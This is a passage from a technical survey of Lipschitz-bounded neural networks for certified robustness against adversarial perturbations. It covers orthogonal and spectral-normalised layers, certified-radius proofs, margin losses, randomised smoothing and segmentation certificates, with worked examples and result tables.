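where I is the identity matrix and the norm sums the squared entries. WᵀW equals I when the columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the penalty is zero for an orthogonal matrix. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks every singular value towards zero.

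Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would take too much computation. Cisse and colleagues took one small step instead, following each ordinary update with

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values slightly above 1. With β = 0.5, repeated updates take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98. Brau and colleagues show that repeating the update with this β is an established method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. But Cisse and colleagues set β to 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, where one update moves a singular value of 1.5 only to 1.4994. The method therefore relies on many small corrections, each of which the classification loss can counteract. Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly clustered around 1 in a fully connected network, but the method doesn't guarantee a limit on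 them.

Residual networks need a further change because a residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. The block's constant can therefore be 2 even if those layers have a constant of 1, and ten such blocks could give a bound of 1,024. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average, using learned, nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The average has a constant of at most 1 if its inputs do. Cisse and colleagues applied only ordinary weight decay to the final layer, so the constant of the whole network was not fixed at 1.

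The table gives the accuracy of Parseval and ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, with perturbation size as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm. Adversarial training used a one-step attack on half of each batch.

| Perturbation | Ordinary | Parseval | Ordinary, adversarial training | Parseval, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| 0.3% | 90.2% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 92.5% |
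| 0.6% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 76.6% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| 2.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 84.9% | 84.5% |

Parseval training slightly improved clean accuracy and did better than adversarial training against the two smallest perturbations. When the perturbation size was 2.2%, it raised the ordinary network's accuracy by only two percentage points, while adversarial training raised it by 18. The averaging also mattered, since a version with the orthogonality penalty but ordinary residual sums had 61.4% accuracy at that perturbation size, lower than the undefended network.

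These results are weak evidence of robustness. All the perturbations were small. For an image whose pixels are about half the maximum value, a budget of 8/255 is about 6% of the image's norm. The attack was a single-step ℓ∞ attack, although the penalty controls the ℓ2 constant. No multi-step attack was run to check whether the networks had merely become harder to attack in one step.

### Dividing by the largest singular value

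Training with a penalty can leave a layer's Lipschitz constant above its target. A parameterisation avoids this by computing the layer's weights from unrestricted numbers, θ, using a formula that always keeps the constant within the limit. Ordinary gradient descent can then change θ freely.

Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training image generators, uses the simplest formula. It divides the weight matrix by its largest singular value. Computing that value exactly takes a lot of work for a large matrix, so engineers estimate it by power iteration:

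1. Start with a vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply it by W. The length of the result is the current estimate.
3. Multiply the result by Wᵀ, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the next v.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. For W = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with two equal entries, the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00.

The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early leaves the layer's Lipschitz constant too high. If the true value is 2 but the estimate is 1.58, dividing by the estimate gives a layer with a constant of 1.26 instead of 1. Ten such layers have a product bound of 10.5 instead of 1. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the value from above, such as Gram iteration, when someone will rely on the bound.

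Spectral normalisation does not make the product bound tight, even with exact spectral norms. It sets the largest singular value of each matrix to 1, but the others can be much smaller. For example, it turns diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) into diag(1, 0.05) and diag(0.05, 1). The product bound for these two matrices is 1, but the true Lipschitz constant of their composition is 0.05.

### Making every weight matrix orthogonal

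The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to image classifiers in 2021, makes all the singular values equal to 1. It takes any square matrix θ and subtracts its transpose to give A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign. The layer's weights are then

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has rows (3, 1) and (0.5, −2). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the formula gives a matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Its columns have length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and they are perpendicular, so Q is orthogonal. Q rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. The diagonal entries of θ have no effect because they cancel in the subtraction.

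Q is orthogonal for any θ. Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose Qᵀ is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). I + A and I − A commute, so QᵀQ = I. The inverse in the formula always exists because a skew-symmetric matrix cannot have an eigenvalue of −1.

Luo and colleagues note that the formula cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. In the plane, it can approach a rotation by 180 degrees but never reach it, and it cannot come close to a reflection.

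The matrix inverse adds the most computation, because training has to compute it and differentiate through it on every pass. Once training ends, an engineer can compute Q once and store it, so a fully connected layer needs no extra computation when it runs. Convolutions take more work. The Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of those matrices orthogonal. The resulting filter is as large as the image, so the layer has to apply it in the frequency domain, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse every time the layer runs.

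### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

The third approach starts with orthogonal weights and changes the optimiser so that they remain orthogonal. In two dimensions, for example, the rotations form a circle, with one point for each angle. An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line and so leaves the circle, whereas this kind of optimiser moves along it.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach to train networks with up to two billion weights. They convert the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix A and update the weights X by

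X ← X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is orthogonal, so the updated weights stay orthogonal. Computing the full series for the exponential at every step takes too long, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms are enough. LipNeXt stops after A²/2 when the norm of A is below 0.05 and uses more terms for larger steps.

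For a rotation by 0.03 radians, using only I + A would lengthen each column of the weights by 0.045%, and 10,000 such updates would make the columns about 90 times their correct length. Including the extra term, A²/2, reduces the error to about one part in ten million per update, or 0.1% after 10,000 updates. LipNeXt removes the accumulated error at the end of each pass through the data by computing all the singular values and resetting them to 1.

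The paper's algorithm omits the step that makes A skew-symmetric, although the general formula includes it. Implementing the algorithm as printed would not keep the weights orthogonal.

The optimiser works on matrices, not on convolution filters, so Hu and colleagues needed another way to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. They first asked which filters preserve all distances when applied to one channel at a time. Their answer was a filter with a single nonzero weight of 1 or −1, which just shifts the image and may reverse its sign. In one dimension, a filter that preserves distances must give perpendicular responses to two separate bright pixels. If the filter has more than one nonzero weight, the pixels can be placed so that their responses overlap at only one position. The dot product of the responses is then the product of the filter's first and last nonzero weights,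 which isn't zero, so the responses aren't perpendicular. This argument needs an image nearly twice as wide as the filter. Hu and colleagues state the result for any size, but on a row of three pixels that wraps around, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves distances.

Each LipNeXt block therefore multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one position, and applies another orthogonal matrix. Shifting a quarter of the channels gave 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.2% for shifting none and 79.0% for shifting all. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel discards information about where features were. In place of ReLU, the block takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the activation has no flat region.

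The extra work is at most five matrix multiplications per update. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, an earlier network that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million weights. LipNeXt is faster partly because it trains in a 16-bit format that does not suit BRONet's complex numbers. Brau and colleagues caution that this makes the Lipschitz bound depend on the rounding errors of the whole training process.

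The methods differ in how firmly they limit a layer's constant and in when they need extra computation:

| Method | Limit on each layer's ℓ2 constant | Extra work in training | Extra work in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval penalty | Near 1, with no guarantee | One correction per update | None |
| Spectral normalisation | 1, if the estimate is not too low | Power iteration | None |
| Cayley transform | 1, apart from rounding | A matrix inverse on every pass | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
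| LipNeXt's optimiser | 1, apart from rounding and truncation | A few matrix products per update and a correction per pass through the data | None |

### Can these networks represent enough functions?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that limiting the Lipschitz constant of every layer rules out useful functions as well as steep ones. They thought a function could still be accurate without a large Lipschitz constant overall. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images they sampled were at least 0.392 away from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ∞ norm. A function with a small constant could therefore classify those images correctly and tolerate perturbations of 0.196, about six times the usual budget of 8/255. The function they constructed compares each input with stored examples and would probably do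 badly on new images, but it shows that the data allow for robustness.

They objected that the product bound can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and a small ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the ℓ∞ norm, the first layer has a constant of 1 and the second a constant of 2, so the product bound is 2.

Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2 in this norm. They added the total change in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of its slopes at the two ends. For a function with a constant slope of 1, the total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU never increases this total, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's ℓ∞ constant, so a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. The slope of |x| goes from −1 to 1, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be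 at least 2. The same argument rules out close approximations of |x| with a smaller bound, because they too need slopes near −1 and 1. No finite bound is enough for a whole sine wave, because its slope keeps changing.

They claimed that the limit also applies to ℓ2, wrongly reasoning that a matrix's ℓ2 constant is never larger than its ℓ∞ constant. A matrix with the single column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ constant of 1 but an ℓ2 constant of √2.

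An alternative to multiplying the layers' separate bounds is to bound two layers together. For the network that computes |x|, this method checks every combination of active units. With one unit active the slope is 1 or −1, and with both active the slopes cancel, so the bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues found that this method gave better results than the product bound on MNIST. But it includes combinations of units that can never be active at the same time, so it also becomes very loose for functions that oscillate.

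In 2019, Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. For example, a network can compute |x| by producing the pair (x, −x)/√2 in the first layer, sorting it so that the larger value comes first, then subtracting the second value from the first and dividing by √2 in the last layer. Each step has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it does not flatten the function as ReLU does. Anil and colleagues proved that networks of this kind can approximate any Lipschitz function with one output, but Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. LipNeXt's absolute values work similarly, because sorting a pair of numbers is equivalent to rotating them, taking one absolute value and rotating back.

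Residual connections allow a network to keep ReLU. Furuya and colleagues describe a layer of the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

which is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if τ is between 0 and 2 divided by the squared spectral norm of W. With one input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which is exactly −|x|. The subtraction reverses the slope where ReLU is active, so neither side is flat. In 2025 the same three researchers proved that networks of such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region.

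Goujon showed in November 2026 that plain ReLU networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, to within any tolerance, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. These are ordinary feed-forward networks without residual connections, in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. The function may have any number of inputs and outputs. A month earlier, Brau and colleagues had described the case of several outputs as unknown. Goujon proved the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

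The proof starts from a finite set of inputs x with target outputs y. It places each input in a larger space as (x, 0) and moves it gradually to (0, y). A network with these limits cannot make the move in one step, but it can come close through J small turns, each of which shrinks the result by a factor of cos(90°/J). Ten turns preserve 88% of the output's size, and 100 turns preserve 98.8%. Each turn consists of many simple operations that rotate the values, cap one coordinate and rotate back. ReLU can cap a value t at c by computing c − ReLU(c − t).

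The theorem guarantees only an approximation, so it is consistent with earlier proofs that ReLU networks with such limits cannot compute |x| exactly. It disproves Huster and colleagues' claim that the limitation they found extends to ℓ2. Their ℓ∞ result still stands, so a defender who limits each layer's ℓ∞ constant cannot rely on Goujon's theorem. The theorem also does not bound the network's width or depth, or show that training would find a suitable network. GroupSort and residual connections may therefore still be better in practice.

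### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Transformers split an input into tokens, such as image patches or words, and represent each one by a vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all of them. To find the weights for one token, the layer multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, takes the dot product of that token's result with every other token's, and applies softmax, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

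The problem arises because the attention layer multiplies tokens by one another, so the size of some tokens determines how sensitive the output is to others. Softmax is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is ½ in every ℓp norm.

Suppose there are three tokens, t, M and −M, each a single number, and all the learned matrices equal 1. When t is zero, the first token gives equal weight to all three and its output is zero. If t rises slightly, some weight moves from −M to M. The slope of the output at t = 0 is (2M² + 1)/3, which is 1 for M = 1, 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. The slope grows without bound as M increases, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant.

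The Lipschitz constant does have a bound if the tokens have limited size. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a proof that this bound grows as the square root of the number of tokens. Four times as many image patches would double the bound for each layer, and these increases multiply in the product bound for the whole network.

Kim and colleagues (2021) replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, so distant tokens receive almost no weight. In the example with M = 10, this lowers the slope from 67 to about 1. The layer is Lipschitz even if the size of the tokens is unlimited, but its bound still grows with the number of tokens. Another method rescales the attention scores during training.

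LipsFormer (2023) changes other parts of the transformer as well. It scores tokens by the cosine of the angle between them, which does not grow with their size, and scales down each block's contribution to the residual sum. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides a token's entries by their standard deviation and so can greatly amplify a token whose entries are nearly equal.

Furuya and colleagues rebuilt attention so that it resembles their residual layer. A token x becomes

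x − η · Σ wⱼAyⱼ,

where the yⱼ are the tokens it attends to, A is a learned matrix, the weights wⱼ come from softmax and η is a step size. With one number per token, the slope of the weighted average as x changes is the weighted variance of the values Ayⱼ. That variance lies between 0 and the largest squared value. If η is at most 2 divided by this largest square, the slope of the whole expression lies between −1 and 1. The same condition works for vectors.

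The guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the tokens, and each layer needs its own limit on η. The constant of 1 applies only when x changes and the other tokens stay the same. An attacker can change every patch of an image at once, and Furuya and colleagues prove only that some finite constant exists for changes in the other tokens.

According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet matched convolutional networks in the size of the perturbations it can provably withstand, and Lipschitz limits on transformers have been more useful for stabilizing their training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could apply a gradient penalty to a Swin transformer because such penalties do not need a global Lipschitz constant.

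## From a Lipschitz bound to a guaranteed radius

If a network's Lipschitz constant is known, one forward pass is enough to prove that a prediction is stable. The pass gives the margin, and the constant limits how much the margin can shrink per unit of perturbation. Dividing the margin by that limit gives a certified radius around the image within which the predicted class cannot change.

### Proving the certificate

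Suppose that a network puts class 1 first for an image, and that its list of class scores is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ changes the scores by a vector d whose length is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of class 1 over class 2 changes by d₁ − d₂, which is the dot product of d with (1, −1, 0, …, 0). That vector has length √2, so the lead can fall by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The same limit applies to every other class, and class 1 leads each of them by at least the margin. Therefore no perturbation smaller than

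margin / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result and used it to certify larger networks than earlier methods could handle.

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.3, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is about 0.49. In the worst case, the perturbation lowers the first score by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, so they meet at 1.65. This moves the scores a distance of √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.49.

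Bounding each score separately gives a smaller radius. If we know only that no single score changes by more than L‖δ‖, the first score could fall by that much while the second rises by as much. The margin could then shrink by 2L‖δ‖, and the radius would be 0.35. The joint bound rules this out because two scores that each change by L‖δ‖ change the whole list by √2L‖δ‖, which exceeds the bound. In the ℓ∞ norm, the factor is 2 even with a joint bound, as Brau and colleagues note, because every score can change by the full amount at once.

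A defender can often guarantee a larger radius by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between each pair of scores. Suppose that everything before the last layer is 1-Lipschitz, and that the last layer's weights for the two leading classes are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The difference between these vectors has length 0.63, so a margin of 0.7 gives a radius of 1.1. The general formula uses the joint constant of the two scores, which is 1.34, and gives a radius of only 0.37. The pairwise bound helps most with similar classes, whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

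Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, combined pairwise constants with a tighter bound on the network. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. Because x/2 is linear, its part of the bound can use the constant of the product of the weight matrices on either side, and only |x|/2 needs the product of their separate constants. For the matrices diag(2, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 2) from the previous section, the bound falls from 4 to 2.1, which nearly doubles every radius.

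### Local and global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already proved a guarantee that uses only the slopes near the image. If the network assigns x to class 1, no perturbation smaller than

min( R, min over j of (f₁(x) − fⱼ(x)) / max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ R of ‖∇f₁(y) − ∇fⱼ(y)‖∗ )

can change the answer. Here f₁ and fⱼ are class scores, ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm and R is any positive distance. The proof follows the straight line from x to the perturbed image. At each point on the line, the lead of class 1 over class j falls at a rate of at most the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. The fraction is therefore a safe distance as long as the line stays within R of the image, which is why the guarantee cannot exceed R.

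Suppose the margin is 0.7 and can fall at a rate of at most 1 within a distance of 0.5 from the input, but at a rate of up to 10 further out. The global bound gives a radius of 0.7/10 = 0.07. Choosing R = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5, because 0.7/1 is larger than R and the local bound holds only within R. A global constant reflects only the sharpest changes in a classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko argued that local bounds suit robust classifiers, which should be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them.

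They could compute the local bound only for networks with one hidden layer, because the computation grows rapidly with depth. On these networks, the local guarantees were on average 1.4 to 8 times as large as those from a global bound. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. On a small MNIST network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the computed bound was about 40 times the true global constant. Using the local constant instead of the global one would have enlarged the radius by only 13%. After training designed to enlarge the certificates, the bound was only 1.4 times the estimated constant. The true constants may be higher, since these estimates come from the steepest gradients found in a search. Still, the estimates suggest that the main problem was the loose bound and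 that training can tighten it.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that a global constant can in principle certify as much as a local one. If a classifier has local certificates of radius ε at two images with different labels, the images must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise a point halfway between them would need both labels. This makes it possible to build a second classifier whose score is the distance to a boundary midway between the classes. Its slope is 1 everywhere, and it certifies the same finite set of images. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that training will find such a function.

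### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

The local guarantee improves when the differences between the scores' gradients are small. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore added to the loss a multiple of

(1/K²) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖₂²,

averaged over the training images, where K is the number of classes and the sum covers all pairs of classes. Because it uses differences, it ignores changes that raise every score equally.

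This penalty, like other gradient penalties, acts only at the training images, so the certificate requires a separate calculation. It improved both the guarantees and the resistance to attack on MNIST, but it did not significantly improve the guarantees on CIFAR-10. In a 32-layer residual network, attacks required perturbations two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout. However, clean accuracy was slightly lower, training took ten times as long, and no guarantee was available for a network that deep.

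### Why a small constant is not enough

Dividing all the scores by ten reduces L to 0.1 and the margin to 0.07, so the radius is still 0.49. A large margin is also uninformative without L. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. It was 10.2 at the image and fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

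Rescaling the scores before training does matter, because cross-entropy depends on their absolute size. Suppose a two-class network with L = 1 classifies one image correctly with a margin of 0.5 and misclassifies another with a margin of −0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is 1.6 times as large for the misclassified image as for the other. Multiplying all the scores by 16 raises L to 16 and this ratio to about 3,000. Training therefore mainly corrects errors when L is large, but also keeps enlarging the margins of correctly classified images when L is small.

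Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, measured the effect by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several fixed Lipschitz constants. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255 (0.141 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1). The last column gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

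| Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 36/255 | Under AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improved all three results, including certified accuracy. Raising it further increased clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy.

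The certificates also became looser as L increased. At L = 128, almost a third of the network's predictions stayed the same under an attack with 3.5 times the certified radius, yet fewer than 1% had a certificate. A gap this large suggests that most of the missing certificates are due to a loose bound rather than fragile predictions, although an attack can miss adversarial examples.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

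Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training builds a target radius r into the loss by adding √2 · L · r to every score except the correct class's before computing the cross-entropy. If the correct class scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.3, with L = 1 and r = 0.5, the runner-up's score rises to 2.01. The image is then penalized as if it were narrowly misclassified, because its guaranteed radius of 0.49 is below the target.

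The result is also an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because a perturbation of size r can raise a wrong class's score relative to the correct one by at most √2 · L · r, and cross-entropy increases with each of these differences. Minimising this bound is therefore a certified defence in the sense of Silva and Najafirad.

On MNIST, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation of 0.97 that an attack needed against the ordinary network. On the house-number photographs of SVHN, a 16-layer network trained with the method kept 55.1% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 17.9% for a Parseval network, but its clean accuracy was 96.4% instead of 98.3%. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to including batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values, in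 the Lipschitz bound. In Parseval networks, batch normalisation can undo the limits on the weights.

Leino and colleagues' method, GloRo, adds an extra class that means "not certified". In the tighter form of the method, its score is the second-highest score plus the most that the lead could shrink within the target radius. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 1.3, a target radius of 0.4 gives the extra class a score of 1.87, so the network returns its usual answer. A target of 0.5 gives 2.01, so the network returns "not certified". Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and the extra class is never the correct label, so a low loss requires predictions that are both correct and certifiable. GloRo correctly classified and certified 63% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

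Fazlyab and colleagues instead penalise small certified radii directly, but only for images the network already classifies correctly. Their loss uses a smooth approximation of the smallest ratio of a lead to its pairwise constant, so every competing class, not just the runner-up, influences training.

A network with a limited slope cannot have a large margin everywhere. If two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 1. With a target radius of 0.4, radii of 0.9 and 0.1 would certify only one of the images, while 0.5 for each would certify both. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces the BRONet architecture and a logit-annealing loss. The loss reduces the reward for margins that are already well above the target, so training can concentrate on images that still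 lack a certificate. BRONet uses orthogonal layers for most of its depth, but its first layers have a more flexible Lipschitz limit, which improved training in practice.

### LiST: choosing the constant by calibration

The best constant depends on the data and the training method, so engineers usually find it by trial and error. In July 2026, Chiron and colleagues proposed choosing it by calibration. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

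After each pass through the data, LiST finds the number T that best calibrates the network on held-out images when the scores are divided by it. It then divides L by T, which tightens the limit if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to constants of around 35, within 3% of one another.

Calibration and robustness are different goals, and this constant favours clean accuracy. The network reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The certified figure is uncertain, because a separate table gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Subtracting 3 from the correct class's score during training, which works like the added term in Lipschitz-margin training, raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%, close to the result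 for a fixed constant of 4. The main benefit is better calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.2 percentage points instead of 13.5.

Certified accuracy was much lower on harder datasets. Without the subtraction, LiST certified 10.4% of images on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 12.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Clean accuracy was 57.3% on CIFAR-100 and 42.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

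Chiron and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under the same ℓ2 attack. The adversarially trained network had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, compared with 76.9% and 53.0% for the more robust LiST network. On this architecture, the network with a guarantee was about ten points less accurate on clean images and nine points less accurate under attack.

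These percentages cannot be compared with scores for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Concentrated on a single value, it changes that value by 36 levels, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8.

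### Gains from generated data

Like adversarial training, certified training benefits from more data. Brau and colleagues report that training on images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, improved both BRONet and LipNeXt, the billion-weight network described in the previous section. In some experiments with Lipschitz-bounded networks, generated images raised certified accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

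The returns from adding training data diminish quickly. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as much data.

### Randomised smoothing as Lipschitz control

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound without changing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If the image changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one. The share of copies assigned to each class therefore changes gradually, even if the network's own predictions change abruptly.

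The rate of change is easiest to calculate for a classifier with a flat decision boundary at a distance D from the image. A noisy copy stays on the correct side with probability Ψ(D/σ), where Ψ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Applying the inverse, Ψ⁻¹, to the vote share gives D/σ, which changes by 1/σ for each unit that the image moves. As Brau and colleagues explain, Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that the transformed vote share can't change faster than this for any classifier. The transformed vote share of each class is therefore Lipschitz with a constant of 1/σ.

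The certificate follows in the same way as before. Each class has its own bound, so the difference between two of them has a constant of 2/σ, and the radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the two leading classes. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. More noise increases the radius if the vote shares stay the same, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

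Nobody can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose there are two classes, σ is 0.25 and every noisy copy gets the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, with 100 copies, we can conclude only that the true share is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.38, while 10,000 copies give a radius of 0.80. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one pass, and its certificate has no sampling error.

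### Segmentation and text

The difference in computation matters most when a network makes many predictions at once, as in semantic segmentation, where it assigns a class to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified the share of pixels that stay correctly classified under attack.

Each pixel has its own certified radius. Counting every pixel whose radius is below the budget can overestimate how many an attacker can flip, because the Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all the scores, and flipping one pixel uses up some of that change. For ℓ2 perturbations, the squares of the radii add up. If three pixels each have a radius of 0.1, a budget of 0.1 can flip only one of them, and flipping two takes at least 0.14. The certificate bounds the number of flipped pixels by adding their squared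 radii, from smallest to largest, until the total exceeds the squared budget.

Massena and colleagues compared this method with randomised smoothing on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The smoothing certificates allowed a failure probability of 0.1%.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
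| 0.1 | Smoothing | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

Smoothing gave the stronger guarantees when it had enough samples, partly because it can use an unconstrained network. It also took about 600 times as long. The statistical tests for each pixel evidently took most of that time, since doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only three seconds. The difference in time may therefore be smaller for ordinary classification, which needs one test per image.

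The guarantees can still be too weak to be useful. Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. They could guarantee only that attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 would make it miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

Text needs a different measure of distance because a letter can't be changed by a small amount. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that uses an extension of the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The method then certifies in a single pass that a given number of edits will not change a prediction.

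### Does a low constant cost accuracy?

Scaling down all of a network's scores by the same factor lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing any answer, so a low constant does not in itself reduce accuracy, though also requiring large certified radii can. Chiron and colleagues cite Béthune and colleagues (2022) for this trade-off, in which the scale of the scores in the loss determines the balance between accuracy and robustness.

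When two images from different classes lie closer together than twice the target radius, no classifier can certify correct predictions for both, so some loss is unavoidable. Such pairs explain little of the loss on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. As the previous section explained, a suitable classifier could tolerate ℓ∞ perturbations of just under 0.196 on 95% of the images that Huster and colleagues sampled. It could also tolerate ℓ2 perturbations of that size on those images, because a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is never larger than its ℓ2 norm. Leino and colleagues cite a similar point by Yang and colleagues (2020), who showed that a function with a small local Lipschitz constant can classify well-separated data robustly.

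Such a function has to work on new images as well as those already collected, and nobody has found a training method that produces one. The gains from extra data suggest that part of the difficulty is learning a smooth boundary from too few examples. Better loss functions and tighter bounds may further reduce the drop in accuracy, but we can't infer how much from the existence of a robust classifier.

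### What a norm ball leaves out

An ℓ2 certificate can fail to cover changes that people hardly notice. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide on a black background. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, which changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of √40, or about 6.3. Anyone would still read the digit as a 1, but this distance is four times the radius GloRo certified on MNIST.

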